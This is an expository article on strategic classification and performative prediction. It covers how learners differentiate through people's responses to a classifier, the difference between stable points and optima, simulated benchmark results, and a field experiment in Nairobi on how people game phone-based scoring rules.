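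To find that derivative, take someone who moves and pays less than $B$, so that $\mu_2 = 0$. At the solution the score is exactly $\delta$, and the gradient of the cost with respect to $z$ equals $\mu_1$ times the gradient of the score. Both conditions must still hold after a small change in $\theta$. The implicit function theorem lets us differentiate them and solve for the change in $z$, without going back through the steps of the solver:

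$$\begin{bmatrix} \nabla^2_{zz}\mathcal{L} & -\nabla_z h \\ \nabla_z h^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} dz/d\theta \\ d\mu_1/d\theta \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \mu_1\, \partial^2 h / \partial z\, \partial\theta \\ -\,\partial h / \partial\theta \end{bmatrix}.$$

The bottom row means people move just enough to stay on the boundary. On the line, where $h = z - t$, it gives $dz/dt = 1$. The bottom row also means movers contribute nothing to the total gradient, even when the boundary is curved, as long as the loss depends only on the score.

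This derivative does not capture people starting or stopping moving. It describes how someone who keeps moving adjusts, and the indirect derivative is zero for anyone who stays put. With the full set of conditions, the matrix can't be inverted for people who are about to change their behaviour, either because they are exactly at the threshold or because their lowest-cost move costs exactly $B$.

In practice the derivative is also approximate. Geary and colleagues replace the matrix inverse with the first few terms of an infinite series, and during training they tightly limit the number of steps used for each response.

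For curved scores, the forward pass may find only a local solution. Both papers state that it finds the best response if the score and cost are convex, but the score needs to be concave, so that the accepted region is convex. For example, the score $z^2 - 1$ is convex and accepts everyone at least 1 away from zero. Someone at 0.2 can pass by moving to 1 at a cost of 0.64, but a solver might settle at −1, which costs 1.44. A linear score is both convex and concave, so the guarantee holds for linear classifiers.

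### Comparing responses when the true one is unknown

Nobody can compute the exact best response to a neural network, so it is hard to tell which approximation is better. Geary and colleagues compare two responses by the sets of people whose decision each one changes. Their agreement measure is the number of people in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it runs from 0 to 1.

They call a response reputable if it changes someone's decision only when the best response would do so too. To ensure this, they return each person to their original features unless the proposed move leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. Any move that meets both conditions proves that the best response would also get the person accepted. A reputable response can therefore miss people but never wrongly include them, so its agreement with the best response is the number of people whose decisions it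 changes divided by the number whose decisions the best response changes. Of two reputable responses, the one that changes more decisions is closer to the best response.

For a linear classifier trained on data about bank customers leaving, the gradient response changed the decision for 3.05% of people and the Lagrangian response changed it for 24.45%. At least 24.45% of people could benefit from moving, so the gradient response found at most about an eighth of them. The Lagrangian response found more people than the gradient response on all nine data sets with linear classifiers, and on eight of the nine with neural networks.

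These counts don't show how many people the Lagrangian response missed. Geary and colleagues set the cost on each data set so that about half the people could get a different decision from a linear classifier trained on the original data. In the linear tests, the Lagrangian response found between 0.32% and 37.64% of people. Either the share who could get a different decision changed for the classifiers they tested, or the response missed many people. An exact formula exists for linear classifiers, but the comparison does not include its counts. The counts also don't measure how far people move or the cost of moving.

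The choice of response also matters in training. In the 2025 paper, Geary and colleagues trained neural networks on credit data, updating them on the changed features without the indirect derivative, and tested them on people who followed the Lagrangian response. The network trained on the Lagrangian response was 54.33% accurate, compared with 50.08% for one trained on the gradient response and 50.00% for one trained as if nobody moved. The improvement was small, and the network trained on the Lagrangian response was less accurate than the others when nobody moved.

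### People who misjudge the rule

Jagadeesan and colleagues smooth the population instead of the individual. In their noisy response, each person makes an exact best response to slightly wrong parameters:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\gamma f_{\theta + \eta}(x') - c(x, x')\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The error $\eta$ differs from person to person and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter. It stands for anything that makes people miss the target, such as a poor understanding of the rule or imperfect control over their own features. The model adds this error to the target because adding it to the final features could make people spend more than acceptance is worth.

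Each person's response still jumps, but at a different threshold, so the population changes gradually. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that if the parameters change by a distance $d$, the share of the population in any given group changes by at most $d/(2\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, shifting the threshold by 0.1 changes any group's share by at most 10 percentage points. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the bound is 100 points, which is the largest change possible.

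On the line, someone who starts less than 1 below the threshold passes only if they overestimate it, but not by so much that they give up. The probability of this is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x - t + 1}{\sigma}\right) - \frac12,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is always below 1/2, because anyone who underestimates the threshold stops short of it. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the movers gather ever closer to the threshold, but about half of them remain just below it. The error rate therefore doesn't approach the one for exact best responses, even though people's features do.

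This changes the best threshold. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the error is 7.6% at $t = 0$, 9.5% at $t = 1/2$ and 17.4% at $t = 1$. The best threshold is $t = 0$, the same as if nobody moved. Raising it keeps out some unqualified people, but it wrongly rejects more of the qualified people who now have to move and often miss. The direction of this change agrees with a general result of Jagadeesan and colleagues for a single feature. Under mild conditions, the best threshold for exact best responses is at least as high as for any response in a broad class that includes the noisy one.

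Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed the noisy response as a model of behaviour, without a method for training by gradient descent through it, but a gradient is easy to derive. Sampling an error for each person and differentiating with that error held fixed would miss the jumps again. Instead, the learner can use the fact that changing $\theta$ shifts the whole distribution of the parameters that people act on. For a loss $\ell$ computed on the changed features, the indirect derivative is

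$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell \cdot \eta / \sigma^2\big].$$

The forward pass simulates people who estimate the threshold with random errors, and the backward pass weights each person's loss by their error. If unqualified people who overestimate the threshold give up, and their losses are lower as a result, the learner can infer from the weighted average that a higher threshold would make more of them give up. This estimate accounts for everyone who starts or stops moving when the threshold changes, and it doesn't require differentiating the response. It becomes noisier as the error scale $\sigma$ shrinks, so the learner has to simulate more people.

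The table shows what each model implies on the line. The error column assumes that people make exact best responses. If they followed the noisy response instead, the threshold in the first row would do worst of those listed.

| Model used by the learner | Best threshold if the model is right | Error under exact best responses | Does the derivative include people who start or stop moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
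| Lagrangian response | 1 | 0 | No |
| Response layer, $\tau = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.21 | Yes, gradually |
| Response layer, $\tau = 0.2$ | 0.55 | 0.11 | Partly, since some jumps remain |
| Gradient response | 1/2 | 1/8 | No, since nobody starts or stops |
| Noisy response, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0 | 1/4 | Yes, on average |

The learner must also know $\sigma$. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating it by asking a random sample of people how they understand the rule, which avoids trying out harmful classifiers on the public. But their guarantee is weak when the estimate is wrong. If the learner overestimates $\sigma$ by 10%, the bound allows an error rate 46 percentage points above the best achievable, even with a single feature, though the actual gap may be far smaller.

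### Gradients from deployments alone

A learner with the wrong model of costs can compute a precise gradient of the wrong objective. The alternative is to deploy classifiers and observe how people respond.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that knows neither people's costs nor their original features. In each round, the learner deploys a linear classifier, one person arrives, and the learner sees only the features the person chooses to present. People still make best responses. For a broad family of costs, the paper's algorithm has a loss close to that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, taking into account how people would have responded to that classifier. The learner has to keep changing its classifier while it makes real decisions.

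Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, dropped the assumption of best responses and estimated the indirect derivative from past deployments. They assume that the data people produce follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution, whose parameters $f(\theta)$ depend on the classifier in an unknown way. The indirect derivative is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell \cdot \left(\frac{df}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \log p(z; f)}{\partial f}\right],$$

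where $z$ now stands for a person's features and label together, and $p$ is their probability density. The learner can compute everything here from current data except $df/d\theta$, which it estimates by comparing deployments. For example, if the average score is 1.0 under one classifier and 1.2 after a parameter rises by 0.1, the estimated slope is 2. The first few updates use only the direct derivative, until the learner has enough deployments to compare.

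This method accounts for people who start or stop moving, because the data include their behaviour. However, it needs a smooth density, and exact best responses pile people up at the threshold. Izzo and colleagues suggest a mixture of normal distributions, which can approximate any smooth density but can only represent such a pile by spreading it out.

The number of deployments is a bigger obstacle. Izzo and colleagues' method must estimate the slope from at least as many past deployments as the classifier has parameters. A linear classifier with 11 features and an intercept needs at least 12 deployments. A neural network with the same inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units, the size that Geary and colleagues used, would need more than 18,000. Each deployment also needs enough applicants to estimate the new distribution, and some applicants will get worse decisions because the learner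 is experimenting.

Geary and colleagues list *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) among more recent work on total gradients. However, the paper's convergence proof concerns a stable point, where retraining leaves the classifier unchanged. A learner can look for such a point without the indirect derivative.

Comparing deployments is also harder when people take time to respond. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the method to data that depend on both the current classifier and the state of the population before deployment, and proves that the extended method converges. Without this extension, a bank that changed its rule every month could mistake late reactions to last month's rule for the effect of the new one.

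## What does a learner do differently when its gradient includes people's responses?

A learner that can compute both parts of the gradient can follow the total gradient or only the direct derivative. In the second approach, called frozen-response training, the learner works out how people would change their features, then treats the changed features as ordinary data. In code, the two procedures may differ by a single command that makes the software treat the changed features as constants, but they can produce different classifiers.

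### A gradient in two parts

Let $R(a, b)$ be the expected loss of classifier $a$ on the data that people produce in response to classifier $b$. The strategic risk of $\theta$ is then $R(\theta, \theta)$, because people respond to the same classifier that judges them. Its gradient is

$$\nabla R(\theta, \theta) = \nabla_1 R(\theta, \theta) + \nabla_2 R(\theta, \theta).$$

The first term is the derivative with respect to the classifier that judges people, with the data held fixed, so it is the direct derivative averaged over the population. The second is the derivative with respect to the classifier that people respond to, which is the indirect derivative for the whole population. It includes the effect of people who start or stop moving, which a derivative computed person by person can miss. Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*,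 call the two terms the non-performative and performative parts of the gradient.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second term with a seller who raises prices and ignores the lost sales. Suppose a seller with a profit margin of $m$ per item sells $100 - 10m$ items a day, for a daily profit of $m(100 - 10m)$. The direct derivative is $100 - 10m$, the profit gained per unit increase in margin if sales stayed fixed. The indirect derivative is $-10m$, the profit lost because customers leave. The two cancel at $m = 5$, where the daily profit is 250. A seller who follows only the direct derivative keeps raising the margin until $m = 10$, where sales and profit are both zero.

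Izzo and colleagues show that in a problem of the same form, if gradient steps with the direct derivative converge, they converge to exactly twice the best value, as they do here.

The seller's prices in this example drive customers away, though the seller never intends this. Frozen-response training has the same limitation. The learner adapts to the data that earlier classifiers produced. People also respond to each new classifier it publishes, but its objective doesn't reward it for producing better data.

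### Stable points and optima

Perdomo and colleagues named two places where a learner might end up. A classifier is a stable point if it has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performative optimum has the lowest strategic risk of all classifiers when each is judged on the data it would produce. In strategic classification, the performative optimum is the learner's best choice in the Stackelberg game. Stable points are closer to the equilibria of a game in which the learner and the applicants choose simultaneously.

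Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the published forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of $1/2 + \theta$ for heads, and heads then comes up with probability $0.7 + 0.2\theta$. The original example also has a second kind of coin, with everything reversed. The forecaster wants to minimise the squared error.

- Retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At this stable point the forecaster announces 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time.
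- The optimum is $\theta = 1/3$. The forecaster announces about 83%, and heads comes up about 77% of the time.

The optimal forecast puts heads at 83% when it actually comes up 77% of the time, yet its expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Someone who saw only the data from the optimal forecast would want to lower the forecast to 77%. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, the optimum need not have the lowest loss on the data it produces.

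At a stable point, the data a classifier produces give no evidence that another classifier would do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A learner can check stability by collecting current data and retraining, but it generally can't use current data to confirm that a classifier is optimal, because those data don't show how people would respond to a different one.

### When retraining settles down

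Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is well behaved and people respond weakly enough. Their measure of the response is its sensitivity $\varepsilon$. When the classifier's parameters change by a distance $d$, the data must shift by at most $\varepsilon d$ on average. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least some $\alpha > 0$. Its gradient must also change by at most $\beta$ for each unit by which the data change. Retraining then converges whenever

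$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$. In the coin example each round multiplies it by 0.2.

The proof shows that successive changes to the classifier shrink. Each change shifts the data, which moves the best classifier, but strong curvature in the loss limits how far it moves. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, with a loss that is linear in the parameters, the classifier can jump forever between the two ends of the allowed range, however weakly people respond.

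If the loss also changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the data, every stable point lies within $2L\varepsilon/\alpha$ of every optimum. The choice between frozen-response training and the total gradient therefore matters little when people barely respond, but it can matter a lot as their responses get stronger.

Following the total gradient can also fail. Perdomo and colleagues found cases where retraining converges but the strategic risk is concave, so descent on it runs to the edge of the allowed range. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn more generally that a point where the total gradient vanishes need not have a low risk. Cyffers and colleagues, however, found that the risk is convex under fairly general assumptions when the shift in people's features is linear in the parameters.

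None of these guarantees covers a plain count of errors, which is neither convex nor smooth. On the line, this loss breaks the theorem's conditions even though the response is moderate. Between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, raising the threshold by 0.1 shifts people's scores by less than 0.05 on average, so the sensitivity is at most 1/2.

### Learning and steering on the line

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk of a new classifier $\theta$ by comparing it with the classifier $\phi$ that is now in use:

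$$R(\theta, \theta) = \underbrace{R(\theta, \phi)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta, \theta) - R(\theta, \phi)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The first term in the equation is the loss on today's data, and the second is the change in loss when people respond to the new classifier. The equation is a tautology, but it quantifies each way of lowering the loss. For a small change in the classifier, the direct derivative is the slope of the first term, and the indirect derivative is the slope of the second.

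On the line, suppose the bank has published $t = 0$. The unqualified quarter who moved are now at exactly 0, and the error is 1/4. The bank considers $t = 1$. On today's data, this threshold would correctly reject the unqualified quarter at 0 but wrongly reject the qualified quarter between 0 and 1, so the error would still be 1/4. Once people respond to the new threshold, the error is zero, so the whole gain comes from steering how people respond.

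| Change of threshold | Error before | Error of new threshold on current data | Error after people respond | Change from learning | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just above 0 | 1/4 | about 0 | about 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | +1/8 | −1/4 |

A learner that only retrains would choose the first row. A threshold just above 0 separates the two classes almost perfectly on the current data, but nearly everyone it would reject moves up a little further. The learner then retrains on the new data and raises the threshold again.

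When the threshold $t is between 0 and 1, a quarter of the population sits at exactly $t$, and a share $t$ of this group is qualified. On frozen data, raising the threshold slightly would reject the whole group, which lowers the error only while most of the group is unqualified. Retraining therefore stops near $t = 1/2$, with an error of 1/8. With 1,000 people spaced 0.004 apart, the learner needs about 125 deployments to reach that point, because each round raises the threshold only to the next person above the group.

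If the threshold rose from $t = 1/2$ to 1, qualified people would keep meeting it, while unqualified people would give up one after another. The frozen data at $t = 1/2$ leave out this response, which makes it look as if a higher threshold would reject as many qualified people as unqualified ones. A learner that minimises the strategic risk takes the response into account and raises the threshold to 1. The last row of the table shows how much the learner relies on the response, since the same move would double the error on the data from $t = 1/2$.

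The threshold that retraining settles on depends on the starting threshold. If the learner changes the threshold only when the data indicate an improvement, every threshold from 1/2 to 1 is stable, including the optimum. A bank that started at $t = 1$ would stay there without modelling anyone's behaviour. The bank that raised its threshold from 0 to 1/2 also changed what people do. An eighth of the population, all unqualified, stopped moving, and another eighth, all qualified, started to move.

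The size of each part can also depend on the order of the two changes. The split above changes the threshold first and lets people respond afterwards. Suppose instead that people first respond to the new threshold while they are still classified by the old one. For the change from 0 to 1, the error falls from 1/4 to 0 at this stage, so the gain is again all steering. For the change from 0 to 1/2, the error falls from 1/4 to 1/8 at this stage and then stays there, so the gain that counted as learning in the table now counts as steering. Anyone who claims that some percentage of a classifier's accuracy comes from steering therefore needs to state the order and the starting point.

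### A few people who never respond

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the stable points on the line disappear if some randomly chosen share of people never change their features and everyone else makes exact best responses. Retraining then swings between two thresholds indefinitely. In their simulation of 100,000 people, large swings appeared even when almost everyone responded.

Their proof assumes that the probability of being qualified rises steadily with the score. On the line, it jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 0, but a short calculation gives the same result. Suppose a share $p$ of people at every score stay where they are, whatever the bank does. When the threshold $t$ is between 0 and 1, the people who respond leave an empty gap below it, so lowering the threshold within the gap changes nothing for them. However, the bank would then accept some of the qualified people in the gap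 who never move and whom it now wrongly rejects. Any threshold above 0 therefore looks too high on the data collected under it. At $t = 0$ the threshold looks too low, because raising it slightly would exclude everyone who has just moved up to it.

The learner keeps raising the threshold until dropping back to 0 looks better. This happens at

$$t = \frac{1 - p}{2 - p}.$$

If one person in ten never responds, the threshold climbs to about 0.47, falls back to 0 and starts again. The true error falls from 22.5% to about 13%, then rises back to 22.5%. The threshold $t = 1$ would have an error of 2.5%, since its only mistakes are the qualified people between 0 and 1 who don't respond.

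This result is as much about exact best responses as about retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved that at least one locally stable point exists if the population's response is smooth enough, as it is when people misjudge the rule by random amounts. This holds even when some people never respond. A bank's threshold may swing from year to year because applicants calculate very precisely, but it could also swing for many other reasons.

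### Nine data sets

Geary and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly in 2026. They trained neural networks on nine data sets using the Lagrangian response, with or without the indirect derivative. They trained others using the frozen gradient response, and others as if nobody responded. At test time, people followed whichever of the two simulated responses got them accepted at a worthwhile cost. The table gives the percentage accuracy after these responses.

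| Data set | Nobody responds | Frozen gradient response | Frozen Lagrangian response | Total gradient | Last column minus the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.75 | 67.55 | 81.30 | 85.50 | +4.20 |
| Credit card default | 81.55 | 81.32 | 82.23 | 82.53 | +0.30 |
| Employee | 74.87 | 76.58 | 76.80 | 76.91 | +0.11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20 | 56.42 | 60.81 | 64.19 | +3.38 |
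| Houses | 93.31 | 93.19 | 95.13 | 96.00 | +0.87 |
| HR Analytics | 78.84 | 80.25 | 78.71 | 78.21 | −0.50 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.18 | 63.60 | 85.96 | 64.46 | −21.50 |
| Statlog | 71.00 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 71.00 | +1.50 |
| Water quality | 60.11 | 57.56 | 58.29 | 62.30 | +4.01 |

In Geary and colleagues' experiments, the total gradient gives the highest accuracy on six data sets, ties with ordinary training on Statlog, and loses on two. These results are more mixed than their claim that it "consistently" gives higher accuracy. On HR Analytics it is the least accurate of the four methods, by a small margin. On Mobile c36 it is more than 21 points behind frozen-response training, and they don't explain the gap.

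Three of the six wins, on bank churn, Give Me Some Credit and Houses, are clear. The other three leads over the next-best method are within the error bars, which reflect only the size of the test set and not variation between training runs.

The last column is the fairest test of the indirect derivative because both methods there use the same response. The total gradient is ahead on seven of the nine data sets, but averaged over all nine it is 0.85 points behind. Without Mobile c36, it leads by about 1.7 points on average. Someone choosing a training method could reasonably try the total gradient and compare it with the frozen version before relying on it.

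Geary and colleagues used accuracy on held-out data after simulated responses to tune the learning rates and decide when to stop training. The strategic risk therefore influenced which network was chosen under frozen-response training, even though the direct derivative ignored how people would respond to a change in the network. This may have narrowed the gap between the methods in the comparison.

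The experiment simulated every response, including those for a data set of water samples, one of nine data sets used, even though water samples cannot respond to a classifier. The comparison therefore measures how well the methods optimise against a given model of behaviour. A bank would still have to check whether its applicants fit the model.

### Why the extra term can hurt

The uneven results are less surprising given that, for people who move to the boundary, the exact indirect derivative cancels the direct one. Including the indirect derivative therefore removes these people from the gradient.

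This can do harm, for example with the hinge loss on the line. For $t$ between 0 and 1, three groups contribute to the direct derivative.

- Unqualified people who move are a share $(1 - t)/4$ of the population. Each contributes −1, which pushes the threshold up.
- Qualified people who move are a share $t/4$. Each contributes +1, which pushes it down.
- Qualified people just above the threshold, who pass without moving, are a share 1/4 and also contribute +1 each.

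The sum is $t/2$. The same formula holds for $t$ between −1 and 0, so frozen-response training settles at $t = 0$, with an error of 1/4. At that point, the upward push on the threshold from the unqualified movers equals the downward push from the people above the threshold. The indirect derivative cancels the upward push but not the downward one, which is why the threshold fell to −1/2 in the earlier calculation.

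| Training on the line, starting at $t = 0$ | Where it ends | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, direct derivative only | 0 | 1/4 |
| Hinge loss, direct and indirect derivative of each person | −1/2 | 3/8 |
| Retraining in small steps to minimise errors | about 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Strategic hinge | 1 | 0 |

The learner in the second row computes an indirect derivative but ends up furthest from the optimum because it omits the jump term, which accounts for people who stop moving.

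It is unclear whether something similar happened on Mobile c36. A neural network trained as if nobody would respond had 29% movers there, more than on any other data set, which fits the explanation. But Give Me Some Credit also had many, at 21%, and the total gradient did better there. The approximations in the method also prevent the two derivatives from cancelling exactly. Adding the jump term on these data sets would be more informative than further comparisons without it.

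### Reading a learner's aim from its gradient

An indirect derivative in the training code means that any change in people's features counts in a classifier's favour if it lowers the loss. Unqualified people giving up and qualified people having to do more to stay above a rising threshold count equally if they lower the loss by the same amount. The derivative is not evidence that the designers wanted either result, since they may have added it only to avoid errors after deployment. Whether steering is objectionable depends instead on what it does to people and what they know about it.

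The absence of the indirect term is even weaker evidence that a learner does not steer people. Neither Hardt and colleagues' algorithm nor the strategic hinge has a separate indirect derivative, yet both choose $t = 1$ on the line and depend on the qualified quarter making the effort to move. A learner can also train several classifiers on frozen data and then pick the one that does best after people respond. This selection also favours steering, though it uses no derivative of the response.

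How a learner compares candidates is a better guide to its aim than the terms in its gradient. If it scores each candidate on the data that candidate would produce, it can benefit from steering. Its choices can also reveal its aim. Given the data from $t = 1/2$, a bank that only fitted current applicants would have no reason to move to $t = 1$, because its error on that data would rise from 1/8 to 1/4. A bank that makes the move to reduce errors is counting on people to respond.

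How much a learner can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move their data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the largest average change in people's data that a firm can cause through its choice of classifier its performative power. For losses that vary smoothly with the data, they show that a learner that fits current data perfectly can gain at most a constant multiple of this power by steering instead. A lender whose applicants ignore its rule would gain nothing by including the indirect derivative.

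## When does the trained classifier really change what people do?

A learner that trains on a response model changes the behaviour of simulated people. In the example on the line, training raises the threshold to 1 because the modelled applicants move up to meet it, whether or not real applicants would. Suppose a share $q$ of real applicants respond as the model predicts and the rest stay put. The error is then $(1 - q)/4$ at $t = 1$ and $q/4$ at $t = 0$, so the higher threshold is better only if more than half of real applicants respond.

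Real people will behave like the simulated ones only if they learn the rule, are able to change their features, and respond roughly as the model predicts. The learner must also have enough power over them to make the change worthwhile, and must keep the rule in place long enough for them to respond.

### Traces in real scores

If people chose exact best responses, many scores would fall right at a cutoff and few just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite two cases besides credit scores where researchers looked for this pattern. One is Yelp, which rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star. The rounded rating can strongly affect how many customers come, so a restaurant just below a rounding point has a reason to post fake reviews. A 2012 study found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at those points.

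The number of students at each score on New York's high school exit exams jumped at the pass marks because teachers raised scores that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Students still wanted to pass, but unlike the teachers, they could not choose their exact scores.

As with credit scores, a smooth distribution doesn't show that people ignore a rule. Insiders who know the formula can respond more precisely. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of a Colombian welfare programme where local officials learned the eligibility formula. The gaming that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

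### A field experiment in Kenya

Researchers can find out how a rule changes behaviour by assigning rules at random. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) trained a scoring rule through a model of people's responses, then tested it on people who could earn money by gaming it. They write that they know of no other work that has estimated, deployed and evaluated such a rule under real gaming.

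The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Kenyan lenders use similar apps to compute credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

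The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, pay did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could observe each person's usual behaviour $x$. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. From the changes in behaviour, the researchers estimated each person's costs of changing behaviour as a matrix $C_i$. In the third kind of week, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 US dollars, to people it classified as having a certain trait, such as being a high earner.

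Payment was a linear function of behaviour, $\alpha + \beta \cdot x$. With quadratic costs, a person's best response is to move from $x$ to $x + C_i^{-1}\beta$, so people change a behaviour more when it pays more or costs less. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[y_i - \alpha - \beta \cdot (x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big]^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the payment that the person's true income or other trait calls for. The weights $\beta$ appear both in the payment and in the behaviour, so the gradient includes the direct and the indirect derivative. Since payment rises smoothly with the score, there is no threshold and the response has no jumps.

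For comparison, they trained a standard rule on the assumption that behaviour would stay as it was in the control weeks. They used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak features. They randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and either hid it or showed it. People who saw the rule got the formula in plain language and sliders for working out their earnings (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). The table gives the typical error in a weekly payment (the root mean squared error) in dollars, pooled over all the traits.

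| | Standard rule | Response-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if behaviour stayed the same | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted, if people saw the rule and responded | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Observed, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Observed, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When people saw the response-aware rule instead, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. Anticipating responses therefore removed 59% of the increase in error from showing people the rule, with a standard error of 18.7 percentage points.

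The response model correctly predicted which rule would do better, but it predicted an advantage of $3.76, and the observed advantage was $0.51. Most of the gap comes from the standard rule, which did much less badly than predicted, possibly because people responded less to penalties than to rewards, which the model treats alike. The model also leaves out the limits on payments. People received between 50 and 1,000 shillings a week, so anyone who reached the maximum had no reason to go further.

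Both rules were also weak predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, so a lender with a more accurate model could lose more from gaming.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the indirect derivative, because the standard rule ignored responses altogether and the researchers did not test frozen-response training on people. They also did not test how people respond to a hard threshold or a neural network. Levanon and Rosenfeld, and Geary and colleagues, trained neural networks through response models, but tested them only on simulated responses.

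### Knowing the rule

In Kenya, people usually changed their behaviour in the direction that earned more money only when they could see the rule. Of the estimated changes in behaviour, 38.5% went in that direction when the rule was hidden and 75.4% when it was visible. For example, the standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. People who did not know this sent an average of 12.5 more texts and made 4.7 fewer calls a week, while those who did sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, so the pooled percentages are better evidence.

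Hiding a rule may only delay gaming. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the rule, took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

Ghalme and colleagues (2021) studied people who must guess a rule that the learner hides. A wrong guess can hurt or help the learner. Suppose the problem is one-dimensional, and everybody holds the same belief about the threshold and responds exactly to it.

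| What people believe about the threshold | Error at $t = 0$ | Error at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 too low | 0 | 25% |
| Correct | 25% | 0 |
| 0.2 too high | 20% | 5% |

If people underestimate a threshold of 1, everyone who moves stops short of it, including all the qualified people who needed to move. Even a tiny underestimate has this effect, but the harm from an overestimate grows gradually as more qualified people give up. A learner that chooses its threshold by assuming full knowledge so has a strong reason to explain the rule clearly. At $t = 0$, however, an underestimate helps the bank because the unqualified people who move also stop short.

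Even a clear explanation may not be enough. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative applying to college. An AI system would score the application on either two or four features, such as a résumé and a cover letter. Participants saw a bar chart of the features' true weights and divided ten hours of work among them. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 and any further hour by 1.

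When the features had similar weights, 35 of 52 participants found the best allocation, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. With four unequally weighted features, only 1 of 24 did. In the two-feature version, the best allocation was 8 hours on the more important feature, but people spent an average of about 6 hours on it. With four features, they spent about 4 hours too few on the most important one, and 18 people spent time on a feature that should have received none.

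Ebrahimi and colleagues describe most of these mistakes with a formula from research on how people perceive probabilities. With two features, someone perceives a weight of $z$ on the first feature as $\exp(-(-\ln z)^\gamma)$ and assigns the remaining weight to the second. A smaller $\gamma$ means a stronger distortion. They estimate that $\gamma$ was at most 0.64 in the two-feature version. At that value, people would treat weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as about 0.6 and 0.4. Some participants made a different mistake and favoured whichever feature started lower, even when the weights were similar.

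Participants gave advice about a hypothetical application, and people might take more care over a real one. But participants also saw the exact weights and knew how much each hour of work would achieve, which applicants seldom do. So if a learner publishes a linear rule, some people will probably put effort into the wrong features. Ebrahimi and colleagues proved that such mistakes can raise or lower the learner's loss, depending on whether most of the people affected are qualified or unqualified.

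### Being able to move

Some behaviours are much easier to change than others. In the Kenyan experiment, an extra cent of reward per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week, but an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. In general, outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and simple counts were easier than measures of variability.

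People also differed in their ability to change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who said they had good technical skills found it 9% easier on average.

These differences matter because a learner can easily correct for a change that is the same for everyone. On the line, it does this by raising the threshold. For a linear payment, it can subtract the average increase from the intercept $\alpha$. But it can't subtract a different amount for each person without knowing who finds it easy to move.

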